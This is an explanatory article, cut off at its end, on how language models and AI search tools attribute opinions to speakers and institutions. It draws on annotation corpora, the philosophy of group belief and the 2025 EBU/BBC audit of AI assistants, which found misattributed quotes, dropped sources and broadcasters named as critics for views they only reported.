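# How language models attribute views to institutions, and how they get it wrong

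## Who holds a view: speakers, publishers and institutions

Attribution means saying whose words or opinions one is passing on. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search tools, have to do this whenever they summarise news reports, court judgments or policy papers, because these documents often describe what other people think. A model can describe an opinion correctly but attribute it to the wrong person or institution. If it wrongly names a newspaper, a court or a bank, it gives the opinion an authority it never had. Broadcasters that audited AI assistants found that the assistants had attributed views to them that they had only reported.

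A short invented article shows how many owners a few sentences can have. The *Morning Ledger*, a newspaper, prints this:

> OPINION: GUEST COLUMN
>
> By Ana Keller, an economist at Northgate Bank. She writes in a personal capacity.
>
> (1) The finance minister, Jonas Reeve, said on Monday that his cap on mortgage lending will bring house prices down within a year. (2) Young families will be able to buy again. (3) This is wishful thinking. (4) Builders are already cutting their plans because of the cap, and fewer new homes will mean higher prices. (5) Reeve added that the central bank expects rents to hold steady. (6) I expect them to rise.

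Sentence 2 has no "he said" in it. It belongs to Reeve all the same, since Keller dismisses it in the next breath.

| Claim | Who holds it | Who reports it | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap will bring house prices down within a year | Reeve | Keller | Keller |
| Young families will be able to buy again | Reeve | Keller | Keller |
| The cap will push prices up, because builders are cutting back | Keller | – | Reeve, by implication |
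| Rents will hold steady | The central bank, if Reeve has it right | Reeve, and Keller after him | Keller |
| Rents will rise | Keller | – | The central bank, by implication |

The table omits the *Ledger*, which printed the column, and Northgate Bank, which pays the column's author, because neither has said anything about the cap.

The *holder* of a view is the person or body whose view a statement expresses. The *publisher* is the outlet, court or other body that issues the document containing the view, here the *Ledger*. *Capacity* is the role in which someone speaks, such as spokesperson, private individual or guest contributor. Keller's byline includes her employer and a note that she is not writing as its representative. *Stance* is whether a holder or publisher asserts, doubts, rejects or merely reports a claim. *Endorsement* means presenting a claim as true or right in one's own voice.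 Keller endorses sentence 4 and pointedly does not endorse sentence 1. *Attribution cues* are the words that tie a claim to its holder, like "said" in sentence 1 and "added" in sentence 5.

### How linguists record attribution

Computational linguists have been marking up these relations in newspaper text since at least the early 2000s. Pareti's *PARC 3.0* describes a corpus (a collection of annotated text) with 19,712 attributions in articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. Each attribution has a source (the words that mention the holder), a cue and a content. In sentence 1, the source is "The finance minister, Jonas Reeve", the cue is "said", and the content is the claim about house prices. Annotators could also mark a supplement, which is anything else relevant to the attribution, such as "on Monday".

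A program that looked for a name, the verb "said" and a pair of quotation marks would miss most of the attributions Pareti counted. Proper names make up only 40% of the sources. The rest are mostly common nouns ("analysts") and pronouns, and in 7.7% of cases the text mentions no source, as with "reportedly". Direct quotations account for just over 14% of attributions, while 72% are paraphrases without quotation marks. Pareti also counted 1,727 attributions that, like the one in sentence 2 of Keller's column, run across sentence boundaries. The longest spans 27 sentences. Pareti's extraction program, which predates today's language models, got the source, cue and content exactly right in 78% of the attributions it proposed, and found 65% of those in the text.

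People also find some of this hard. Pareti's annotators scored 0.79 on a measure of how consistently they spotted the same attributions, although when two of them spotted the same one, they nearly always agreed on its parts. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) suggests that one reason readers might disagree is that, after a sentence with a verb of saying or thinking, it may be unclear whether the next sentence continues the reported speech or returns to the author. The Czech corpus exists to test this hypothesis, with 512 short segments and five annotators for each. Sentence 2 is unclear in this way until the reader reaches sentence 3.

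Reports within reports need more than three parts. Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie (2004) point out in *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language* that a reader who sees "Sue said, 'The election was fair'" does not strictly know what Sue said, only what the writer says she said. They therefore record every source as a chain. The annotation guide for the corpus, MPQA, defines a nested source as a list of agents that begins with the writer. The chain for sentence 5 would be Keller, Reeve, central bank. The report may have gone wrong at any link. Such chains are common. In the news articles that Pareti's annotators checked for nesting, about one attribution in five was inside another.

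Wiebe and colleagues also separate opinions, fears and other "private states" from what a speaker presents as fact. A man who calls a report "full of absurdities" is expressing an attitude, while a sergeant who says that an incident took place at 2 p.m. is a source of information. One of their worked examples quotes a professor and names his university. The chain of sources includes the writer and the professor but not the university, which appears only in a fact that the writer states about the professor. Northgate Bank should be treated the same way in Keller's column.

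The schemes capture only part of the stance in the column. Pareti proposed labels for the author's stance and the source's attitude, but PARC 3.0 does not include them. It would record that Reeve said prices will fall, but not that Keller thinks he is wrong. The MPQA scheme would mark "wishful thinking" as a negative expression of Keller's, but the 2004 version of its corpus recorded an attitude's target only if it was a person or body, and Keller's target is a claim. FactBank, another corpus, comes closer to stance in one respect. As *Provenance for Linguistic Corpora Through Nanopublications* (2020) describes it, annotators give an event a value for how certain or true it is according to a source in the text. None of these schemes, as described, has a separate slot for the publisher.

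### When a view belongs to an institution

People often attribute beliefs to organisations. In *Group Belief*, Lackey mentions reporters asking whether the Trump Administration "believes in climate change". What would have to be true for the answer to be yes?

On the simplest account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. Philosophers call this account summative because it adds up individual opinions. It works for loose populations. For example, most readers will take the sentence "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil", from Pettigrew's *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2022), as a remark about most Russians.

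An organised body does not necessarily hold a view just because all its members do, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* explains. Suppose every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is immoral, but nobody dares to say so. Few people would attribute that view to the department. Even when members know they all share a view, the group may not hold it. If a company's dress-code and phone committees had the same members, all of whom openly considered spandex unsuitable for the office, only the dress-code committee would have a view on spandex. A group can also hold a view that no member shares, as when politicians vote for a ban because their constituents demand it, though none of them personally favours it.

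Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, proposed joint acceptance instead. On this account, a group holds a view when its members have openly expressed their willingness to accept it together and everyone knows that they have. A member who disagrees may say so but has to make clear that they are speaking for themselves, with a phrase like "I personally believe", or the others may rebuke them. (Keller's "in a personal capacity" serves the same purpose.) The philosopher Raimo Tuomela objected that this account suits a reading club better than IBM, where assembly-line workers never expressed a willingness to accept any view about the year's profits. To address this, Gilbert suggested that the board accepts the view and a convention makes it the company's.

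List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, argues that the two pictures describe different things. An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual opinions, like a poll. A corporate attitude belongs to a group whose members have organised it to form beliefs and goals and act on them. List's examples include the US Supreme Court, companies and universities. The idea comes from his work with Philip Pettit. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, argues that the members of such a group must go along with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice that the group has constructed, whether or not they like it.

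Lackey objects that joint acceptance accounts cannot distinguish a group's belief from a group's lie. *Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press, gives a lightly fictionalised example. The directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all accept the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Because money is at stake, they jointly adopt the official position that smoking does no harm to health, and the company advertises accordingly. On a joint acceptance account, the company believes this position and its advertisements are sincere, although it would be natural to say that the company lied. Lackey's own account, as Pettigrew states it, requires that a significant share of the members believe the claim and that their grounds, taken together, not be incoherent. Schwengerer (2022) replies in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* that Lackey's argument is not decisive.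 Pettigrew thinks that "the group believes" has so many meanings that people should stop saying it.

Anyone summarising a document can mostly avoid this dispute, because they can report a group's position without a theory of what the group believes. An *institutional position* is a view that an organisation has adopted by its own procedure or stated through someone authorised to speak for it. In Lackey's case, Philip Morris's position was that smoking is harmless. Philosophers disagree about whether Philip Morris believed it, so anyone who writes "believed" in a summary takes a side unnecessarily.

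Different procedures can yield different answers. Pettigrew imagines a hiring committee that agrees, after discussion, to put forward Caleb, whom none of its three members had ranked first. Caleb is the committee's choice if its rules leave the matter to discussion. But if the rules forbid discussion and require the committee to add up the members' rankings, its official choice is Agnes, even though the members agreed on Caleb.

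### Speaking for a group

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one person's utterance can count as an organisation's. In the simplest case, the group appoints a spokesperson and gives her a message, which she delivers when the audience can recognise that she is acting in that role. Because the group and the audience both accept the arrangement, her utterance counts as the group's announcement and commits the group to its content. Without the authorisation, she would be speaking only for herself. Real spokespersons have more freedom and answer questions as they come, and an organisation can let some people authorise others to speak for it. A company may therefore announce something that most of its staff know nothing about.

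The authority to speak for a group can be narrow. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, imagines a company lawyer who may speak for the company on legal matters but not on its financial plans, or only at weekends, when the usual legal team is away. No definition could list every such limit, so Marsili requires only that the speaker has the authority to say this particular thing for the group and says it by virtue of that authority. He also draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who divided the role of speaker into an animator who produces the words, an author who chooses them and a principal who answers for them. When a press officer reads out a bank's statement, the bank is the principal, whereas Keller fills all three roles.

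Suppose that on the same day the *Ledger* runs an unsigned editorial in favour of the cap. The paper has its editorial board decide its positions, so the editorial states the *Ledger*'s position, even if two board members voted against it and nobody asked the newsroom. A chatbot that attributed the view in Keller's column to the *Ledger* would report that the paper opposes a measure it supports.

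Whether a spokesperson speaks for an institution depends on the occasion. If Northgate's press officer tells reporters that the bank opposes the cap, then the bank opposes it. The same officer complaining about the cap to a neighbour does not commit the bank to that view.

A court's majority judgment states what the court decided, while a dissent in the same document states only what the dissenting judge thinks. Counting the judges' opinions point by point will not always reveal the decision. In a concrete version of List's abstract example, three judges hear a contract dispute. One thinks there was a contract and the defendant broke it. Another thinks there was a contract but no breach. The third thinks there was no contract, though the conduct would have breached one. A majority believes there was a contract and a majority believes the conduct was a breach, but only one judge believes both.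 The defendant loses if the court's rules have the judges vote on each point, and wins if they vote on the outcome.

Keller's case is easy because Northgate gave her neither a message to deliver nor a role speaking for it, and readers can see this from her byline. It would be harder if the author were the bank's chief economist, whose job includes publishing forecasts in the bank's name, and the column had no disclaimer. Readers could reasonably take the column for the bank's forecast, and only someone who knew what the bank had authorised could tell whether it was. A summary written from the page alone should give the economist's name and job without saying whether the forecast is also the bank's.

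### The errors the column invites

Naming the wrong holder for a view is *misattribution*. Dropping the holder, so that a reported view reads as plain fact, is *attribution loss*. A summary of Keller's column could go wrong in at least these ways:

- It mistakes the contributor for the outlet: "The *Morning Ledger* warns that the mortgage cap will push up prices."
- It mistakes the employee for the organisation: "Northgate Bank expects rents to rise."
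- It mistakes a quoted claim for an endorsed one: "Keller writes that the cap will bring house prices down within a year." The claim is in her column, but she put it there in order to reject it.
- It drops the holder: "The cap will bring house prices down within a year."

Some of these errors do more harm than others. A reader misled about the *Ledger* or Northgate still learns the argument against the cap, whereas the third summary reverses Keller's opinion and the fourth gives no sign that there is an argument. A single sentence can also combine errors. "The *Ledger* reports that young families will be able to buy again" attributes the minister's promise to the newspaper, and many readers will take "reports" as a sign that the paper checked it.

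### Where a search tool can lose the holder

Many AI search tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system fetches passages and a model then writes an answer from them. Keller's byline, the opinion label and the cues can each be lost in this process. These losses are possible but unmeasured causes of misattribution, and a model given the whole column might make the same mistakes.

The system first splits documents into passages, often of a few hundred words. The six sentences would fit in one passage, so the breaks between them here represent breaks between passages in a longer column. Software that extracts the main text from a web page may discard the opinion label and the note about Keller's personal capacity as boilerplate. If it keeps them, they will usually appear only in the opening passage. A split between sentences 1 and 2 separates Reeve's promise to young families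 from his name, and a split between sentences 2 and 3 separates the promise from Keller's rejection.

When a user asks whether the cap will help young families, the system fetches the passages that best match the question. Matching depends mostly on topic, and sentence 2 is directly on topic. The passage containing "This is wishful thinking" may rank lower because those words mention neither families nor houses. Systems often store a page title and a site name with each passage. If the byline is missing, "Morning Ledger" may be the only name the model receives.

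The model then writes an answer from the question and the fetched passages. It has to condense the passages, and "Reeve said on Monday that" is easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without it. If the model credits someone, it has to use a name from the question or the passages, or guess.

Last, the system attaches a citation, typically a link with the outlet's name. The link shows where the words appeared, but if the sentence doesn't say who holds the view, the outlet can appear to vouch for it. Automatic citation scoring may miss this problem when it relies on an *entailment check*, which tests whether a given sentence must be true if a passage is true. A passage that stops after sentence 2 passes this test for "Young families will be able to buy again", even though the answer omits Reeve's name and the passage omits Keller's objection.

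## Broadcasters named as holders of views they only reported

Broadcasters have collected real answers with the same kinds of errors as those about the invented *Morning Ledger*. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked four AI assistants questions about the news, and their journalists graded the answers. One assistant listed Sweden's SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time. Another credited Germany's ZDF with a finding by a researcher in London.

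The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led the audit with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. That figure includes made-up links, missing background and answers that named the wrong pope, so it doesn't measure how often assistants attributed views to the wrong person or institution. Some of the audit's narrower figures come closer to measuring that, and its examples show what the errors look like.

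### How the audit worked

The BBC had first tried the method alone. In December 2024 it opened its website to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them about the news, telling them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who knew the topics found significant problems in 51% of the answers. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 13% of the quotes that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. When the BBC published these results in February 2025, Press Gazette quoted Deborah Turness, the BBC's head of news, who thought part of the problem was that assistants could not tell fact from opinion in news coverage.

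The second round covered 18 countries and 14 languages. Every broadcaster used the same 30 core questions, which the organisers drew from real audience searches. They ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Finland's Yle ran them in Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760 in all. Journalists evaluated 2,709 of these. The rest were refusals, failed attempts and answers nobody was available to read. Some broadcasters added questions about local news. Of the figures below, only the BBC's comparison of its two rounds includes answers to these extra questions, but a few of the examples come from them.

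The testers used the free version of each assistant with its default settings and opened a new chat for each question. They began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

A total of 271 journalists then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They applied five criteria:

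- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotes
- sourcing, meaning whether the sources given support the claims
- whether the answer makes clear what is opinion and what is fact
- "editorialization", meaning that the assistant adds a judgement that is not in the cited source and that readers could take for the broadcaster's
- context, meaning whether a non-expert gets enough background and enough of the relevant viewpoints

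For each one, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". Significant issues were those that made a material difference, such as inaccuracies that could mislead the reader. Staff at each broadcaster rechecked every "significant" rating, and a central team checked the data again.

### The figures that bear on whose view it is

Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Many of these issues have nothing to do with who holds a view, so the table covers four narrower measures that do. It shows the share of answers with a significant issue, except in the last row, which shows the share in which journalists noted the behaviour. Most of the figures for individual assistants are calculated from the counts in the EBU report's appendix.

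| Measure | All four | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion not clearly separated from fact | 6% (176 of 2,709) | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialization or opinions credited to the broadcaster | 6% (141 of 2,221) | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Errors in direct quotes | 12% (128 of 1,053) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| "According to" claims with no link to the broadcaster named | 15% | 4% or less | 4% or less | 54% | 4% or less |

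The figure for opinion and fact is the nearest thing to a rate of attribution errors, but it combines answers that drop a minister's name with answers that replace it with a broadcaster's. Journalists judged only whether each answer was clear about what was opinion and what was fact, and the EBU counts wrongly attributed opinions under the same heading. In 107 of the 176 cases, the problem involved the broadcaster's own content. Journalists also found milder problems in another 474 answers, so about a quarter of all answers had some problem of this kind.

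Many of the 2,709 answers contained little opinion to misreport, such as those to the core question of how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU does not break down opinion problems by question, but it does give the share of answers to each question with any significant issue other than sourcing. That share was 40% for the question of whether Orbán is a dictator and 9% for the World Cup question. The rate of opinion problems would probably be higher than 6% on disputed subjects alone.

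For editorialization, the journalists looked only at the 2,221 answers that used or referred to their broadcaster's content. Again, one question covered both the assistant's own loaded wording and opinions it credited to the broadcaster. The journalists found significant problems in 141 answers. Adding these to the 107 above gives 248, or 11% of the answers that drew on a broadcaster's content. This is a rough upper limit on how often the journalists found a significant problem with a view attributed to a broadcaster under these two criteria. The true number must be lower, since some answers may have failed both criteria and some of the 107 only left out a speaker.

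The figure for direct quotes combines invented quotes, altered wording and wrong speakers, and the EBU does not say how many of the 128 had the wrong speaker.

For Gemini's 54% "according to" figure, journalists counted phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" when the answer linked to a different outlet or to nothing. The figure shows that Gemini regularly credited broadcasters with material that nobody could trace to them. It does not measure how often Gemini misattributed opinions, because the claims were often plain facts.

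### Reporters turned into critics and experts

Gemini's answer to SVT's question about Orbán at first correctly said that SVT and other sources *reported* widespread criticism of his rule. Further down, it said that "critics, including SVT and other news sources, argue" that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. It ended by naming SVT as one of many commentators who point out that he is dismantling liberal democracy, and the link on that sentence led to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. SVT called the answer "deeply troubling" because SVT as a company had not criticised Orbán. The answer had misattributed the critics' views to a broadcaster that reported them.

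Copilot made a similar mistake about the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Copilot wrote that "according to an analysis by ZDFheute", ZDF's news service, climate change had significantly increased the risk of forest fires there. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. "According to ZDF" can mean that ZDF only reported a claim, but "an analysis by ZDFheute" means that ZDF did the research itself.

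Gemini wrote that, according to the news service of the Belgian broadcaster VRT, there would have been no AI revolution without the chipmaker Nvidia. The claim actually came from Tom Simonts, a financial economist.

When the BBC asked about bird flu, Gemini referred to the "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities" that the risk to people remained very low. The EBU objects that the BBC reports what health experts think but is not a health expert itself. It does not dispute the risk assessment, and a fact-checker who checked only that would have found nothing wrong with the sentence.

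In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini wrote that reports by Canada's CBC News "highlight" the role of climate change, listed causes "according to CBC News", and concluded that CBC News "emphasizes" that human-caused climate change had created the conditions for the fires. None of the answer's five links led to CBC. CBC's journalists could not find these statements in their coverage, except in interviews with experts. If Gemini took them from those interviews, the views were the experts' and CBC had only reported them.

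The Dutch broadcaster NOS complained that assistants presented statements by climate experts or politicians as facts that NOS had reported. This error is less obvious because the assistant makes NOS seem to vouch for an opinion without saying that NOS holds it. NOS feared for its reputation for impartiality, and the EBU notes that audiences hold news organisations partly responsible for assistants' errors.

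### Quotes with the wrong speaker

Lithuania's LRT asked ChatGPT about the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. ChatGPT quoted President Volodymyr Zelensky as calling the deal "balanced and fair", but the quote came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economic affairs minister. This misattribution is a milder case than SVT's because both politicians belonged to the same government. A reader would probably still understand Ukraine's position but be mistaken about what its president had said.

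The article that ChatGPT cited named Svyrydenko correctly, but ChatGPT's answer did not. The auditors saved only the answers and their links, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT had received a passage without her name or had received her name and written a different one.

An assistant can also quote the right person but describe them badly. When the BBC asked why Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity attributed a statement to a "commentator" without mentioning that this person was a cousin of JD Vance, the US vice-president. A reader who knew this might give the comment less weight, or at least read it differently.

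### Opinions without a holder

When Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot replied that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. Copilot stated his opinion as fact, which is attribution loss. It also wrote that membership "is considered an effective defense", which presents the claim as an opinion without saying whose it is.

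Copilot made the same kind of error when Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. It answered that the United States was charging its trading partners the equivalent of what they charged it, taking subsidies, taxes and regulations into account. That was the White House's explanation, and Radio-Canada's journalist pointed out that several economists had refuted it. The answer would have been correct if it had begun "The White House says", but without that attribution readers had no reason to suspect a dispute.

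Sometimes an answer fails to distinguish the two sides of an argument. One of Perplexity's answers to SVT about Ukraine and NATO included the claims that a country cannot join during a war and that possible membership was a reason for the Russian invasion. The answer did not make clear that these positions came from opposing sides in the war.

The holder of a view can also get lost when a claim passes through several sources. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer included the claim that the gesture was one of Musk's appeals to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists, and it cited a Wikipedia page. That page attributes the claim to "some media outlets" and cites a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Linguists would record each source in such a chain, but Gemini's answer pointed the reader to Wikipedia without identifying who had made the judgement.

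### Silence read as denial

When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked the same question, Perplexity made a different mistake by treating its failure to find coverage as a denial. It found nothing about a Nazi salute on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded: "Therefore, according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute."

Perplexity invented a stance for a publisher that had taken none. This differs from omitting a speaker's view or attributing it to someone else, because there was no view to attribute. The same reasoning would count the *Morning Ledger* as a supporter of the mortgage cap unless it had printed something against it.

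Assistants also made mistakes about whether a broadcaster had covered a story. Perplexity told Portugal's RTP that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. An assistant that made both mistakes at once could wrongly say that a broadcaster denied an event it had reported.

### How the toolkit sorts the errors

Alongside the audit, the EBU and the BBC published a catalogue of what goes wrong, for use by AI developers, newsrooms and researchers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines 38 "failure modes", each with an example or two. Four of them cover most of the cases in which an assistant puts a name to a view:

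- **2.3, inaccurate or misleading speaker attribution.** The answer gives a direct quote to the wrong speaker or describes the speaker misleadingly. The toolkit's examples are Svyrydenko's words and Vance's cousin.
- **4.2, misleading or incorrect attribution of opinion.** The answer credits an opinion to the wrong person or organisation, misdescribes the opinion or its holder, or attributes it too vaguely. The definition specifically includes crediting a media organisation with an opinion that it only reported, as happened to SVT and ZDF.
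- **5.1, inappropriate or misleading editorialization.** The assistant adds an opinion of its own without saying so, and readers may take it for the view of a source that the answer cites.
- **6.13, inaccurate or unverifiable sourcing claim.** The answer says that its information comes from an organisation but does not link to anything that organisation published.

In editorialization, the view may not come from any outside speaker. ChatGPT wrote that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The judgement seems to have come from ChatGPT.

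A sourcing claim under 6.13 may be true even if a reader cannot check it. Gemini told Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, several times that its information on the trade war came from "DW and other sources", without linking to a single DW page. DW may well have reported some of it. Better links would fix this problem, but they would not stop Gemini from naming a broadcaster as the holder of a view it only reported. Gemini's answer about Orbán linked to an SVT article and still called SVT a critic.

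The categories overlap, as the EBU acknowledges. An answer with no attribution can fall under 4.2, but the toolkit puts Vondra's opinion and the White House's explanation under 4.1, which covers opinions that an answer does not mark as opinions. It lists the CBC answer under 6.13 because the links were missing, although the main report also says that "emphasizes" made an opinion look like CBC's own. Neither publication counts the answers in each failure mode. The audit therefore shows that more than one assistant credits broadcasters with other people's opinions, in several languages, but not how often this happens.

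### The prompt, the judges and the models

The instruction to use a broadcaster's sources always included that broadcaster's name. The questions that led to the errors described above named SVT, ZDF, VRT, the BBC and CBC. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the instruction by mentioning the broadcaster without using its articles. The testers did not ask the same questions without the instruction, so we can't tell whether or how much it contributed to the errors.

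The instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because all four assistants received it and only Gemini made unverifiable sourcing claims in more than 4% of its answers. But it may well have determined which name Gemini put in the sentence. Without it, Gemini might have credited another outlet or nobody. The instruction also poorly explains the errors about Vondra, the White House and Svyrydenko, where the assistant did not name the broadcaster as the holder of the view.

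In ordinary use, a chatbot may never retrieve a given broadcaster's articles. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about same-day BBC stories and told them to cite their sources. Three of the six cited the BBC in fewer than 1% of their answers, while Grok 4 did so in 28.5%. The researchers suspect that the BBC's restrictions on AI companies explain this as much as search quality does. A chatbot that doesn't retrieve BBC articles has fewer chances to attribute to the BBC a view it only reported. The EBU's rates apply when chatbots can access the broadcaster's pages and the user asks for them by name.

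The journalists who judged the answers worked for the broadcasters that the answers might have misrepresented. Those broadcasters also had an interest in the results, since the EBU (2025) said in its press release that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one company over another, but they could still be stricter when an answer mentioned their own employer. However, an SVT journalist is better placed than most people to know whether SVT has criticised Orbán.

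This matters more for the counts than for the examples, because anyone can check that Clair Barnes does not work for ZDF, but deciding whether an error is "significant" takes judgement. The share of answers with significant opinion problems ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another, though all used the same core questions. Some of that range is probably due to differences in languages and websites, and to chance, since each set had only about 120 answers. Differences in strictness may also contribute, as the EBU concedes.

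Even experts with no stake in the result disagree about whether claims are supported. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience independently judge whether claims in AI answers had support. The specialists' agreement was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The EBU gives no comparable figure for its journalists.

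The audit may also have missed errors. Feedback from the journalists suggests that checking a single answer could take several hours. They would notice a false statement about their own newsroom at once, but they could easily overlook an opinion attributed to the wrong politician unless they opened the source. The rechecks concentrated on issues that a journalist had already marked as significant, so they were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors.

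Finally, the assistants have changed since the test. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published. OpenAI has since released newer models.

The only measurement of change over time comes from the BBC, which took part in both rounds. Significant problems with opinion and fact fell from 12% of its answers (about 43 of 362) to 3% (about 7 of 237), a drop too large to be explained by chance. Copilot and Gemini improved most.

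The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which if anything makes the improvement more impressive. But the second round's organisers had to choose their questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer developing stories, and some definitions changed slightly. The comparison also covers only one broadcaster and one language, and the 3% is half the rate across all 22 broadcasters. Not everything improved, and Gemini still had significant sourcing problems in about 47% of its answers to the BBC.

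### Audits from 2026

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. At an event in Geneva in July 2026, it called for rules on AI and news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported its case with the figures from October 2025. Two other teams tested newer models in 2026, but neither tested whether the models attribute views to broadcasters that only reported them.

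Suzgun and colleagues ran their test for two weeks in February 2026, with 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly, and three others scored above 90%. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy across the chatbots was about 16 percentage points lower. The team sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and found that in 67 (4.5%), the chatbot had attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place.

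That is roughly one in every 190 answers, but the low rate offers limited reassurance because the questions were about facts such as dates, figures and places. Some wrong options did contain misattributions, but the chatbot only had to pick an option, not choose between writing "the BBC says" and "an economist told the BBC". The causes of the errors may be more instructive than the rate. In over 70% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had found a different source with different details. Sometimes it could not find what a particular speaker had said and used general knowledge of the subject instead, which risks attributing to that speaker a view they never expressed.

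The same team also planted errors in questions, including one false attribution. The question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article had credited the figure, 53%, to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that chose 53% had accepted the wrong source from the user.

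Across all the altered questions, accuracy ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4, compared with 88% to 96% for the same four chatbots on unaltered ones. The set was small, with 100 questions per model, all in English, and it mixed false attributions with wrong dates and invented details. Still, the results give some support to the suspicion about the EBU's instruction, because if chatbots often accept a false premise in a user's question, a broadcaster's name in that question could also influence whom they credit.

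In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues gave 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to four newer models: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They scored the responses on source quality, the accuracy of claims and political neutrality. They did not separately score whether the responses attributed views to the right holder, and Gemini's sentence about SVT could pass at least two of their three criteria.

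The source score depends on what type of source an answer cites and whether a state controls it. An answer that linked to an SVT article would earn the same score whether it called SVT a reporter or a critic. To score accuracy, an automated judge extracts claims and checks them against evidence, so it could in principle test the claim that SVT criticises Orbán. But the experts who wrote the standard reserved "false" for claims that evidence clearly contradicts and counted ambiguous ones as true. A page proving that a broadcaster has never argued something is hard to find. GPT-5.5 had no false claims in 91.1% of its answers by this method, but that figure doesn't show how many of those answers attributed views to the right holder.

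### Guest columns, satire and agency copy

None of these audits measured how often an assistant mistakes a contributor's view for the outlet's, and none set out to test guest columns. There is therefore the least evidence about guest columns, where the *Ledger* error is most likely.

The EBU audit contains some related cases, in which an assistant used a satirical piece but left out the label that told human readers it was satire. When Radio France asked about Musk's gesture, Gemini cited "sources from radiofrance.fr" for the claim that he had allegedly given a Nazi salute. The source was a satirical segment, and Gemini repeated one of its lewd jokes. Radio France objected that Gemini was using its name to spread false information without saying that the source was humorous. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column. It presented the columnist's joke, that arriving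 at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now cause hostility, as a finding about society.

Broadcasters' websites also carry other material that is not their own work. Germany's ARD asked why assistants cited its user forums, where audience members post comments, instead of its news articles. The EBU toolkit has a separate failure mode, 6.14, for agency copy that another outlet republishes. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that came almost entirely from news agencies, although the byline named both RTBF and the agency AFP. Perplexity had confused a contributor with an outlet, but the contributor was another news organisation and the content was a death toll, so no opinion was misattributed.

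A language model can credit a journalist by name, as ChatGPT did when Yle asked it about Orbán. It attributed the analysis to Janne Toivonen, the Yle journalist who had written the article it cited. But it then credited him with saying that Orbán had weakened the independence of the judiciary, which the article did not say.

These cases don't show how often the error occurs, and the audit's other results may not apply to newspapers. Public broadcasters try to be impartial, so "SVT argues" is a warning sign to anyone who works there. But a newspaper that publishes editorials does argue for its views. A journalist judging the sentence "The *Ledger* opposes the cap" would have to find out whether the paper had taken a position, and whether the words came from an editorial or from Ana Keller.

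Luis Jiménez of the EBU's news service complained at the Geneva event that AI companies make bylines invisible to audiences, according to Advanced Television. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by publishing the same column as an unsigned editorial, a staff column, a guest column with a disclaimer and a reader's letter, then asking assistants what the paper's view is. Half the questions could name the paper and half could mention only the subject, which would also measure the effect of the prompt, which the EBU's design could not isolate.

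## Machine-written summaries shown under a publisher's name

A news alert on a phone shows an outlet's name and logo beside a line of text. Readers attribute the text to the outlet because its own headlines normally appear there. Alerts rarely contain the words "according to", but the placement works like an attribution cue even though no sentence names the outlet as the source.

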